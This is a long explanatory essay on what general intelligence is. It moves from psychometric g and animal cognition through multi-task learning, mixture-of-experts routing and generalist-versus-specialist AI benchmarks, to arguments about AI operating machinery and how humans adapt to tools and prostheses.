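*My Objections* argues, in reply to Yudkowsky, that evolution gave people a learning process biased towards skills that helped them survive, rather than the skills themselves. People can then change what they learn from, by reading a book or running an experiment. If this is right, the ancestral environment is a poor guide to what people can learn. The bias still affects how easily they learn different things. Cosmides and Tooby note that people learn to fear snakes more readily than electric sockets, even where sockets are the greater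 danger.

### The g factor

Psychologists have separate evidence for general intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Researchers have confirmed this many times since. They use factor analysis to summarise this pattern as a single number for each person, known as g.

Suppose a large group of people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and pattern-finding. The vocabulary scores have a correlation of 0.42 with each of the other two, and arithmetic has a correlation of 0.36 with pattern-finding. (A correlation of 1 would mean that two sets of scores rise in perfect step, and 0 that they have no such relationship.) The simplest model treats each score as

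score = loading × g + a part specific to that test

with all the quantities on a standard scale. If the specific parts are unrelated to g and to one another, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.7 for vocabulary and 0.6 for each of the others fit all three correlations, since 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variance in that test, meaning the spread of people's scores, that g accounts for. Here the shares are 49, 36 and 36 per cent, an average of about 40. Real sets of tests are larger and never fit exactly, so a computer finds the loadings that come closest.

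Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) report in *The evolution of general intelligence* that g typically accounts for 40 per cent of the variation in people's test scores, with narrower groups of abilities and the individual tests accounting for the rest. They also report that g predicts school achievement and job performance better than specific abilities do on their own.

None of this shows that a single mechanism in the brain handles all the tests. In a car park, the expensive cars will probably have better brakes, engines and heating than the cheap ones. Factor analysis of the cars would find a strong general factor, although no single part does both the braking and the heating. Burkart and colleagues describe a model of human intelligence by van der Maas and colleagues that also has no common mechanism. In this model, mental processes start out independent and help one another as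 a child develops. For example, better reading might improve vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary might make reading easier. Children who get further with one process then tend to get further with the others, which produces g.

The statistic also depends on differences between people. If a thousand exact copies of our vet took the tests, their scores would differ only by luck on the day. The scores would not correlate, so there would be no g, yet every copy would be as versatile as she is. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that g is a feature of a population and doesn't measure how general any one agent is.

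One proposal is to measure generality by how consistently an individual solves problems up to a given level of difficulty, and to score this separately from capability, which is how hard the problems it can solve are. On a set of letter puzzles, one person was more general than a computer program but less capable. On another test, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general. Both results apply only to a narrow range of puzzles, but they show that people aren't always more consistent than programs.

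### General intelligence in other animals

Burkart and colleagues reviewed the research on animals and found it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. According to *A Modular Mind?*, a general factor (g) explains 23 to 44 per cent of the variance in mice, which is close to the human figure. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* notes that g has also been reported in dogs and in some studies of birds.

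This would be puzzling if animals' minds were only collections of modules. Some animal behaviour does seem to come from a module. For example, a digging wasp that is interrupted while measuring a hole for its larva has to restart the whole routine. Modules are reliable and need few resources, whereas general ability works through slow learning and may need a lot of brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy. Burkart and colleagues therefore ask why general ability would evolve at all. They favour a cultural explanation, in which young animals build up the skills they need with help from others.

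They also distinguish modules that develop automatically, with fixed content, from those that begin as skills an animal has to learn and become automatic with practice, as reading does for most people. If they are right, a fast and specialised skill in an adult is not proof that the skill evolved.

Their critics doubt that the animal findings concern intelligence. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence “a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait”, and argue that it therefore can't tell us how minds work or how they evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make much the same objection in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, and also have concerns about ranking species by ability. Hauser (2017), in *Of mice and men, nature and nurture,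 and a few red herrings*, accuses the review of assuming that theories of the mind must be either modular or general. That is hard to reconcile with the review's conclusion that minds are a mixture of both.

The statistical objection is as serious for mice as for people. Burkart and colleagues partly anticipated it, writing that researchers still need to check whether g measures general intelligence in animals, especially primates. Even where the figures for animals and people match, the causes may differ. *Intra-individual variation* mentions a proposal that animals rely more on simple association in these tests, while people are more likely to work out a rule.

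### One person or a society

The vet has only a small share of human abilities, and even those depend on the people who invented her anaesthetics, wrote the scanner's manual and built the loader. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) cites Joseph Henrich's argument that human intelligence is distinctive because people learn from one another so accurately that knowledge builds up over generations. On this view, the intelligence that matters belongs to a “collective brain” rather than to any one mind.

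Byrnes gives more credit to the individual. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*, he writes that billions of people created language, science and a world economy from scratch over thousands of years, and that billions of rocks could not have. His point is that cooperation only helps if the members of a group have some ability to begin with.

Discovering something is also much harder than learning it. Many people can learn calculus from a teacher in a year or two, but very few could have invented it. A person could therefore learn far more than she could discover alone, and far more than she will ever have time for. If a skilled job takes five years to learn, she could learn at most nine in a working life of forty-five years. A newborn might grow up to be a surgeon, a crane driver or a mathematician, but almost certainly not all three, and not everyone could manage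 the mathematics. A society fills all these jobs by having different people learn different ones.

One person's versatility lies mostly in what she could learn, while a society also has everything its members have already learned. A person working alone from memory can do far less than the same person with colleagues, a library and a workshop, so anyone comparing people with machines needs to state how much help each side gets.

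### Defining a property from one example

Bakshi considers humans the only example of general intelligence available for study. People have large brains, hands, language, long childhoods and a need for sleep, and we can't tell from one example which of these general intelligence depends on. Bakshi's solution is to keep a feature only if every general intelligence, human or not, would need it. But to apply that test, we would have to know how a mind would manage without the feature.

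Differences between people give us a little evidence about which human features general intelligence requires. Byrnes mentions Christopher Nolan, who had quadriplegia all his life and became an acclaimed author and poet, so a person can do some very demanding work without the use of their limbs. Byrnes also notes that people can live independently and hold down a job without a cerebellum. But everyone has a childhood, so comparing people can't show whether one is necessary, and the few children who grow up without language have usually missed so much else that it is hard to tell what caused their difficulties. Animals could provide more evidence if researchers agreed that g in a mouse and intelligence in a person were the same thing. A machine as versatile as a person would be much better evidence, because any human feature it lacked would be unnecessary for that versatility.

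## One model for many tasks, or many specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues think it would be a mistake to build such a machine as a single model. They say the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't also fold our laundry, because a model's resources are limited, so whatever it puts into laundry can't go into proteins, and because tasks can harm one another. Their main evidence is AlphaFold, whose makers designed and trained it for one scientific problem.

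They write that a combined model might still keep up with the specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by using different parts of itself for different jobs.

### What happens when tasks share a network

Suppose developers train one network to read both X-rays and ultrasound scans. At each step, the training program calculates how each task would change every parameter, then applies the sum of those changes. Any parameter that both tasks use therefore has to suit both.

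Training one model on several tasks helps when the tasks need the same intermediate results, which researchers call features. X-rays and scans both contain edges and outlines, so training on X-rays also improves the edge-finding that the model uses on scans. If there are a million X-rays and only a thousand scans, the model's performance on scans improves much more than it would from the scans alone.

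Sharing can also lead to *negative transfer*, where learning some tasks lowers performance on another. *Recon* (2023) gives conflicting gradients as one cause. A gradient is the slope of the error as a parameter changes, and training moves the parameter in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a single parameter, w, equals 1. Task A's error is (w − 3)², which is lowest when w is 3, and Task B's error is w², which is lowest when w is 0, so training on A raises w while training on B lowers it.

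At w = 1, the slope for A is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4, so raising w reduces A's error. The slope for B is +2, so raising w increases B's error. The slopes add up to −2, so training raises w. If it moves w by a tenth of that total, to 1.2, A's error falls from 4 to 3.24 and B's rises from 1 to 1.44. Training settles at w = 1.5, where the slopes of −3 and +3 cancel out and both tasks have an error of 2.25. Two separate networks, each with its own w, would have reached zero error.

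If the shared network has a second parameter, u, that affects only task A, then A's error becomes (w + u − 3)². With w = 0 and u = 3, both errors are zero. The tasks conflicted before because w was the only parameter and both tasks had to share it.

In a real network, the gradient is a long list of numbers, one for each parameter, and two gradients conflict when they point more than 90 degrees apart. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) proposed removing the part of each gradient that works against the other. For example, if A's gradient is (3, 1) and B's is (−1, 1), the method changes A's to (2, 2). This is at right angles to B's gradient, so a small enough step along it doesn't harm B. With only one parameter, the method would leave nothing, because all of A's gradient works against B. *Recon* reports that methods of this kind don't make conflicts less common, and instead looks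 for the layers of the network where the conflicts arise.

In principle, a generalist can match specialists on every task. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if a language model's average error over a mix of tasks is the lowest possible, its error on each task is also the lowest possible. This is because error on one task can't go below its minimum to make up for excess error on another. A specialist can therefore do better only where the generalist falls short of the best possible result. Real models do fall short, because their size and training are limited.

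### How much sharing costs

Languages are a convenient way to measure how much performance a model loses by taking on more tasks, because each language is a separate task of roughly the same kind. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments in *ATLAS*. When they added languages to a model of fixed size, it got worse at each one, though the decline was smaller in larger models. They estimate that covering four times as many languages, with no loss in any, requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much training text in total.

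The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of text, so it rises to about 3.8 times the original. Training four separate models, each with as many languages as the original, would take four times as much. By these figures, sharing saves only about 4 per cent. But it produces one model 1.4 times the original size instead of four models, and each language needs about a third less text of its own.

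How much tasks help or interfere with each other depends on which ones are combined. In estimates for pairs of languages, English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Languages that share a script interfered with each other less than languages that don't, but the average effect was harmful in both groups. Often, one language in a pair helped the other but got no help in return.

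Researchers have tried much more varied mixtures of tasks. In 2022, DeepMind's Gato used one set of parameters to caption images, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. It scored at least half as well as an expert on more than 450 of 604 tasks. Gato learned many of these tasks by copying recordings of specialist systems that researchers had to build first.

Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, trained networks to predict what happens next in 26 Atari games, using about two hours of play from each. A network trained on all 26 games made larger errors than a single-game network of the same size. But once the shared network passed a certain size, enlarging it further improved its predictions in every game, whereas enlarging the single-game networks made some of them worse.

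### Adding a subject to a trained model

Developers often take a general-purpose model and train it further on one subject, which can make it worse at others. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics alone raised one model's average puzzle score from 9.07 to 21.13 but cut its coding score from 67.46 to 29.59. Training on a broader mix can avoid this problem. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a model trained on an even mix of six subjects improved across them with little sign of interference.

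Nobody can yet predict these effects reliably. *When Domains Interact* (2026) finds that training on other subjects hardly improves puzzle-solving, which is hard to reconcile with the jump in puzzle scores after training on mathematics. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on the same mathematics data changed two models' scores in opposite directions on many other tasks.

Two experiments by overlapping teams show how much the method matters. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with about nine billion parameters, on questions about the shapes of 1,000 proteins, such as whether two points on the chain touch. Its average accuracy on ten other tests, including graph puzzles and spatial reasoning, rose from 45.09 to 48.33 per cent. Accuracy fell slightly in a control run with mismatched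 answers, so the gain didn't come merely from practice with the question format. Gemma-4-12B, a model from another family, showed no clear gain.

Two months later, *Calpha* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained the same Qwen model to help predict whole protein structures, and the model's accuracy on 350 general questions fell from 77.4 to 70.3 per cent. Calpha's training changed all nine billion of the model's parameters, whereas the earlier experiment left them unchanged and trained a small add-on of about 43 million. This may explain the different results, although the training tasks and tests also differed. General text and reasoning made up a quarter of Calpha's language training, and when the researchers cut that share to 15 per cent, accuracy fell by another five points.

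Learning about proteins can improve a model's reasoning on unrelated subjects or make it worse. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that negative transfer occurs, but combining tasks doesn't always cause it.

### Mixture of experts

Many large language models use a design called *mixture of experts*, which divides the work inside the network. Goldfeder and colleagues see its use as an admission that a single set of shared parameters can't do everything well.

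In an ordinary network, every parameter helps to process every token (a word or piece of a word). In a mixture of experts, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The router gives each expert a score, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and keeps only the experts with the largest shares (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026, *RouterInterp*).

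Suppose four experts get scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The router raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives shares of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If the design uses two experts per token, the layer's output is

0.64 × (output of expert 1) + 0.24 × (output of expert 2)

and the other two do nothing. The next token may go to a different pair. Models of this kind can use as little as 2 to 15 per cent of their parameters on each token, so developers can add a lot of capacity without making the model much slower or more expensive to run.

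In a mixture-of-experts model, developers don't normally assign each expert a subject such as law or medicine, though the name suggests they do. The router and the experts learn together, and researchers have to examine the trained model to find out how the work is divided among the experts.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found very little division by subject among experts. They sorted exam questions into nine fields, such as mathematics, law and biomedicine, and recorded the router's choices in three models. In the layers they highlight, two to five experts received much of the routing weight (up to 70.5 per cent) whatever the field. Blocking these experts in a single layer of one model cut the share of correct answers from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent, depending on the layer.

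That experiment has two weaknesses. The researchers didn't systematically block other experts for comparison, so they can't tell how much of the damage would result from disabling any heavily used part of the network. They also usually recorded the router's choices at the last token of each question. In a multiple-choice exam, that token may well be the same in every subject, which would make the routing look more uniform across subjects than it is.

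Lasy and colleagues found that individual experts specialise, but in odd collections of topics. For each expert, they identified the 20 features of the text that best predicted when the router would choose it, then grouped those features by meaning. If each expert had one subject, its features would all fall into one group. In the two models they examined, each expert's features fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with nearly 17 for random features. One possible reason is that unrelated topics rarely come up together, so an expert can handle several of them without confusing them.

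Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, examined the neurons, the small units that make up each expert. For each subject they selected the 6.25 per cent of neurons that contributed most. Two samples of text on the same subject shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, while samples on different subjects shared 15 to 24 per cent. Two random selections would share about 6 per cent. Each subject therefore has its own set of important neurons, but those neurons are spread over experts that also handle other subjects.

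These results partly support the idea that a general model is a set of specialists on the inside. Different subjects use largely different neurons, but the neurons that matter most for medicine can't answer a medical question alone. They depend on the rest of the network, including parts that every subject uses. A mixture of experts is therefore quite unlike a collection of separate specialist systems.

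The idea also makes the argument about proteins and laundry hard to refute. If a combined model falls behind the specialist, Goldfeder and colleagues can blame its breadth, and if it keeps up, they can credit specialisation inside it. Their advice that developers should build specialists is easier to test, because if it is right, specialist systems should beat general-purpose models at the specialists' own tasks.

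### General-purpose models against specialists

Protein folding is the strongest case for specialist systems. At CASP14, a 2020 contest to predict unpublished protein structures, AlphaFold 2 was far more accurate than earlier systems, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026).

The Calpha researchers gave a similar job to four current chat models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). They asked the models to write out the coordinates of 180 proteins without tools. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 means a perfect match with the real shape, and compared them with a randomly wandering chain and with ESMFold, a specialist system. Calpha is a language model connected to a specialist structure predictor.

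| System | FoldBench proteins | CASP16 proteins | Structures released in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random chain | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.138 |
| Best chat model on each set | 0.213 | 0.224 | 0.198 |
| Calpha | 0.821 | 0.667 | 0.909 |
| ESMFold | 0.841 | 0.750 | 0.902 |

The chat models did little better than chance. Calpha came close to ESMFold on two of the three sets, but it relies on two specialist models, one that reads the protein sequence and one that produces the structure. On longer proteins, it scored lower than a system that connected the same two kinds of specialist directly, without a language model. The two systems also differed in how long and how fully they had been trained, so the language model may not have caused the lower score, but including it didn't make the predictions more accurate.

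General-purpose models can predict some properties of proteins, though. In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) changed a single amino acid in an enzyme, at a position the enzyme needs to work. Claude Fable 5.2 called only 3 of the 58 altered enzymes active. When the researchers made the same kind of change elsewhere in the chain, it called all 58 active. They didn't test specialist systems on these tasks, but they cite earlier work in which the best general-purpose model ranked protein variants more accurately than most specialist predictors that use only the sequence, though less accurately than the leading specialist.

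A general-purpose model sometimes beats a specialist by a wide margin. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a very large general model with a specialised biology model trained on the same underlying data. The general model scored 78.14 against 2.57 at predicting how brightly proteins glow, and 72.70 against 19.79 at classifying enzymes. But it was also larger, and its developers had rewritten the training data in more fluent language, so its breadth may not explain the gap. The score of 2.57 also suggests that the specialist was weak.

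General-purpose models have done better in mathematics and coding. In 2024, Google DeepMind's specialist systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A year later, a version of the company's general-purpose Gemini model scored 35 on the 2025 problems. Also in 2025, OpenAI compared a model it had tuned for an international programming olympiad with o3, a newer general-purpose model. Under the contest's submission limit, the tuned model scored 213 on the 2024 problems, and o3 scored about 396, enough for a gold medal.

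In medicine, a general model had already outscored a specialist one. In 2023, Microsoft researchers used careful prompting to get 90.2 per cent from GPT-4 on a set of medical licensing questions, while Google's specialist Med-PaLM 2 had scored 86.5 per cent. This result on a written exam doesn't show that GPT-4 would have been better with patients.

In most of these cases the general-purpose model was newer or larger, so the results don't prove that breadth itself improves performance. But they do show that after a developer tunes a model for one job, the next general-purpose model may do that job better.

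General-purpose models have done best on problems that people can state and solve in words, symbols or code, which are also what these models mostly learn from. Specialists have kept their lead in protein folding, where the answer is a set of coordinates and the specialists learn from a large archive of solved structures. In robotics, however, the general-purpose model π0.7 has matched specialist models on some tasks, including laundry.

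### Getting a specialist to do it

If Byrnes is right, comparisons like the one on protein folding test the wrong thing, because a system as general as a person could download AlphaFold or invent it.

*Response to Blake Richards* applies the same reasoning to any skill the system lacks. Suppose an AI with John von Neumann's abilities needed advertising copy but had no talent for writing it. It could train a second AI with the talents of David Ogilvy, the advertising executive, and ask that AI to write the copy.

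A system that can use AlphaFold gets AlphaFold's results, which is a strong reply to the claim that a general system must fall behind specialists. But downloading a specialist is much easier than inventing one. In Byrnes's own thought experiment, von Neumann has thirty years to do that. Whoever uses a specialist also has to notice when it is needed, give it the right input and recognise a bad answer.

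A small experiment at Anthropic tested some of these abilities. In August 2025, two teams of employees who weren't robotics experts had tried to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, one with help from Claude Opus 4.1 and the other with only the internet. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, without a human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands.

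The tasks included connecting to the dog's camera and its laser distance sensor. On the four tasks that both teams had completed, Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds in total, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. Opus 4.7 also wrote a working program to detect the ball, though the object-detection method it used was out of date. None of the tasks involved creating the low-level controls that move the dog's legs.

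Opus 4.7 still couldn't get the robot dog to fetch the ball. It could move the dog into position behind the ball, but couldn't control the pushes well enough to bring the ball back. The human teams had also failed to write a program that could do this, although people could do it by hand with the controller after some practice. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked.

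These results partly fit Byrnes's picture. The model quickly found and connected parts that other people had made, but struggled when it had to produce a new skill. But the evidence is thin, because there was only one team of each kind, the model had three attempts, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably manage the fetching with more time and better supporting software.

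### One system or many

Richards had anticipated the reply about calling on specialists. In the interview, he pointed out that society already works this way, with some people specialising in art and others in science, and asked to what extent anyone would call that arrangement an AGI. Byrnes answered that he "would absolutely 100% call that an AGI".

One good reason to agree with him is that we let people use tools, so it would be unfair to refuse them to a machine. The vet uses an ultrasound scanner, a calculator and a loader, and nobody thinks she is less versatile because she didn't build them. But a program that only sends tax questions to tax software and scans to a scan reader fails when it gets a job its makers didn't provide for. A system that can find or build the tool it lacks can handle a much wider range of jobs, and some models already write small tools for themselves in puzzle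 games.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could instead take the form of *comprehensive AI services*, a large and growing collection of systems that each do a limited job. Some services would design and test new ones, so the collection as a whole could cover any task people wanted done. People could choose and combine the services they needed, and no single system would need to have all the abilities or pursue goals of its own across all the tasks.

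Byrnes and Drexler could describe the same range of tasks and even the same specialist tools. In Byrnes's picture, one agent understands the whole problem and decides which tools to use or build, whereas in Drexler's no single system has to be in charge of everything. Goldfeder and colleagues are closer to Drexler, since they recommend building the strongest specialists available and combining them where necessary. Both arrangements could be general in range, but only Byrnes's resembles the vet, who applies what she learned in one part of her week to the rest of it.

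That matters if a job depends on knowledge that one system can't easily pass to another. Liu and colleagues give this as their reason for building protein folding into a language model. When a chat model calls a folding program as a tool, it can influence the prediction only through the inputs the program accepts. If a scientist mentions that the protein changes shape when it attaches to another molecule, the program may have no way to use that fact, but a single model might be able to. Liu and colleagues haven't yet tested whether telling Calpha something in words changes the structures it predicts, so this advantage is unconfirmed.

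### The cost of another specialist

If each new task needs a new specialist, the effort of building one matters a great deal. That effort can be small when most of the parts already exist. In the last stage of Calpha's training, the researchers connected the language model to a ready-made structure predictor by training only 8.4 million parameters, which took about 11 hours on eight high-end chips. But they had first retrained the whole language model, and other people had already built the structure predictor. An earlier version with a small structure predictor that started from random parameters had reached a score of only 0.270 by the time they compared it with a ready-made one, which scored 0.672.

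Adapting a general model often takes less training than building a specialist from scratch. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches for making a model for a single language. Adapting a multilingual model gave better results at first, and training a new model from scratch overtook it only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Starting from scratch is the better choice for a developer with enough text and computing, but many languages don't have that much text.

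Specialists can also be combined after training, as *KALAVAI* (2026) did by adding a router. At the larger of two sizes, the combination beat the original model on four of five tests, though by an average of only 0.56 percentage points. At the smaller size, a single model trained on all the subjects together averaged 49.3 per cent. This was about the same as the separate specialists, which scored between 49.1 and 49.6 per cent, although the paper presents the single model as worse.

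For many jobs, the main obstacle to building a specialist is a lack of data. Calpha's structure training used 84,658 protein chains whose shapes scientists had already worked out. Nobody has a comparable archive of fallen trees being cleared from lanes with a borrowed loader. An AI that followed Byrnes's advice and built a specialist for that job would first have to collect the examples, which would take far longer than the vet would need to clear the lane.

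## Why operating varied machinery matters to the question

The vet could work out the loader's controls in the cab, so she did not need recorded examples to clear the lane. An AI that could learn controls as she does would not need a new specialist for every machine. Some researchers think any AI that learns as well as a person could do this. If they are right, a generally intelligent AI could do much physical work without each kind having to be solved separately.

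### The argument from machine operation

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, makes this case in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) and at greater length in a series of essays that the research organisation Forethought has discussed with him.

The argument starts from the fact that one person can learn to control very different machines, such as a car, a crane and an underwater robot steered from a ship. Steering a machine from a distance through its sensors and controls is called teleoperation. Binder points out that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later began building underwater structures and performing surgery by remote control.

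In all these jobs the machine does most of what a body would otherwise do. When a crane lifts a steel beam, the engine supplies the force and the boom supplies the reach. The operator watches the load, judges how it will swing and moves a few levers, so much of her skill must be mental. If an AI could learn as well as she can, it could learn this too, using camera images to see and electronic signals instead of levers. It should therefore be able to operate most machines, given sensors and actuators (the motors and other parts that make a machine move).

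The claim that the skill lies mostly in the mind is roughly right, but the operator built that skill on a lifetime of pushing, lifting and dropping things. Even a newcomer to cranes already knows that heavy objects are slow to stop. The same is true of LeCun's 17-year-old learner driver.

The step from people to AI depends on what "learning as well as a person" covers. Binder means a system that can do essentially every job a person can do remotely. He argues that such jobs, which include mechanical engineering and animation, already require real-time control, spatial reasoning and an ability to predict how objects will move. But if we also count flying a drone as a remote job, an AI that can do every remote job can operate machines by definition. If we leave such jobs out, we still have to find out whether skills learned at a desk transfer to operating a crane. Binder accepts that an AI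 could in principle master programming and paperwork without being able to operate machines, though he doesn't expect AI to develop that way.

Another difficulty is that the large models with good judgement are too slow to make fine adjustments many times a second. Binder answers that a slower model can direct a faster controller, a setup some robotics companies already use.

The argument covers only work that people can do through controls. Nobody delivers calves by teleoperation, so the success of crane drivers and submarine pilots isn't evidence of whether an AI could deliver a calf.

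### How much work needs hands

In July 2026 Binder estimated how much work falls into each category. He used US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to model an economy devoted to building more machines, factories and power plants, with robots and computer chips in place of workers. He used O*NET, a US database of what people do in their jobs, to break that economy's occupations into activities. He weighted each activity by the number of people who perform it and sorted the activities into five categories according to what it would take to automate them. The table merges two of the five categories into one: tasks the new economy wouldn't need and tasks a remote worker could do.

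| Kind of task | Share of tasks | What would replace the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible to do remotely | Over half | Nothing, or software |
| Operating machines such as cars and cranes | 6% | Sensors, and an AI that sends the control signals |
| Perceptual, such as reading a gauge | 8% | Fixed instruments, or a drone that carries them |
| Movement and manual dexterity | 33% | Robot bodies |

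The argument about cars and cranes therefore applies directly to only 6 per cent of the tasks. For the third of tasks that are manual, Binder also needs to show that robots have good enough bodies. Factory jobs account for about half of this work, outdoor jobs for 32 per cent, and maintenance and repair for 18 per cent. He considers repair especially hard to automate because breakdowns vary and often happen in cramped places.

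The percentages are rough because they are based on the number of tasks rather than the time spent on them. If six of the ten activities listed for a fitter's job are paperwork, this method counts 60 per cent of his job as remote work, even if he spends seven hours a day using a spanner.

The activities are also coarse. Gao and Huang (2026) used language models, calibrated with 31 experts, to split 1,961 O*NET activities into 15,817 smaller actions, about eight each. An activity that looks like desk work may include one action that must be done by hand, so someone still has to be there. On their 0-to-1 scale for ease of automation, physical work with tools averages 0.054, while planning and design averages 0.499. These averages come from scores Gao and Huang had earlier given to whole activities, so they don't test each smaller action separately.

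Classifying the work differently would change the shares. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts turning a truck's steering wheel, and even using a computer mouse, as work with the hands. Binder puts driving under machine operation, and most mouse work would fall under remote work. He says a rigorous study of construction would grade every task, from those that machines have already done to those that are truly hard, and that he has not done this.

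His choice of industries matters most for the question of generality. He deliberately leaves out doctors and babysitters because an economy can build robots without them. The breakdown is therefore an estimate about heavy industry that excludes the vet's job.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored 19,000 O*NET tasks from across the US labour market on measures such as how much data exists and how much of the skill is hard to put into words. Maintenance, farming and construction scored as least exposed to AI, and management and science as most exposed. This agrees with Binder about which work is hardest for AI, but Schaal based the index on Moravec's paradox, which made this result likely.

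### How people adapt to new bodies and controls

Binder estimates that people learn to operate an unfamiliar machine passably within a few hours and proficiently within months, and that even the hardest machines take at most several thousand hours to master. LeCun's figure of 20 hours for learning to drive is consistent with this.

People can start using a simple device almost at once. Clode, Dowdall and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating initial usability of a hand augmentation device*, tested an extra robotic thumb on 596 visitors to a science exhibition, aged from 3 to 96. The device straps to the side of the hand opposite the natural thumb. Pressing down with the right big toe pulls it across the palm, and pressing with the left pulls it up towards the fingers. Participants had up to a minute to get used to it, then 60 seconds to move pegs or foam shapes into a basket. Ninety-eight per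 cent moved objects with it, typically taking about four seconds per object.

Nobody is born knowing how to move a wearable thumb with their toes, so picking up foam with one in the first minute is good evidence that people can quickly connect a new movement to a new control. But the thumb makes only two movements, its wearer can see it all the time, and picking up foam that early is still far from skilled work.

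Many amputees use a split hook, two rigid fingers that they open and close by pulling a cable with the opposite shoulder. Binder notes that people farm and weld with these hooks, and concludes that a clever controller can do a lot with a crude gripper. *The SoftHand Pro platform* confirms that amputees still favour hooks over motorised hands for heavy or dirty work, because hooks are light, cheap, reliable and easy to control. Simpler isn't always better, though. According to *HANDSON Hand*, a multifunctional hand won the arm race at Cybathlon 2024, a contest in which people with disabilities do everyday tasks using assistive devices.

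Binder describes the hook as having no sense of touch, which is true of its metal fingers, but *Upper limb prostheses* explains that the wearer can partly judge the grip from forces that reach the body through the harness. This feedback may matter a good deal. In *An exploration of grip force regulation with a low-impedance myoelectric prosthesis*, able-bodied people used muscle signals to control a gripper that gave them limited feedback, and the object slipped in at least 19 per cent of trials. The participants had little training, so practice might have reduced the slips.

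Experiments with numbed fingers show more directly what people can do without touch. In *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes* (2025), Ung, Magnotti and colleagues anaesthetised the thumb and first two fingers of eleven people, who then moved metal pegs in and out of holes only half a millimetre wider than the pegs. All of them finished the task, but more slowly than before. They made up for some of the lost touch by watching their fingers instead of looking ahead to the next step. In one group, the eyes normally ran about 159 milliseconds ahead of the hand while it placed the pegs, but only 73 milliseconds ahead when the fingers were numb.

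Using a tool also changes how the brain represents the body. *The Embodiment of Objects* describes people who, after using a 40-centimetre mechanical grabber, moved their empty hands as if their arms had grown. When they were blindfolded and asked to point to where they had been touched on the elbow and fingertip, they pointed to places that were too far apart. In a similar experiment in *Body Schema plasticity of the arm*, people placed the midpoint of the arm closer to the hand after practising with a tool. *Age-related differences in embodying a tool under visual deprivation* traces the idea to recordings from monkeys' brains, and warns that adjusting a movement to a tool is different from feeling that the tool is part of you.

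These changes have limits. *Obtaining and maintaining cortical hand representation* found that amputees' brains still had a distinct pattern of activity for each finger of the missing hand, much like the pattern in people with two hands. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the brain's map of the body stays stable after amputation. People may therefore learn a new device by building on the brain's existing map of the body rather than replacing it. If so, they learn so quickly partly because they have always had a body, and an AI that has never had one might need much more practice.

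### Brooks on touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks draws the opposite lesson from numb fingers. He describes videos of a woman who takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are anaesthetised, she fumbles, drops matches and takes four times as long, although she can still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles.

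A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure and others to changes in it, including the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. No robot hand has touch sensing close to this. Brooks adds that no human-like robot hand has yet shown much dexterity beyond the task in its demonstration video.

He thinks more training data won't solve the problem because it is the wrong kind of data. Neural networks learned to recognise speech and images from recordings, and engineers had spent decades working out how to record sound and pictures so that a distant person could make sense of them. But we have no established way to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back. Companies such as Tesla and Figure train humanoid robots largely on video of people's hands, which captures the movements but not the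 forces.

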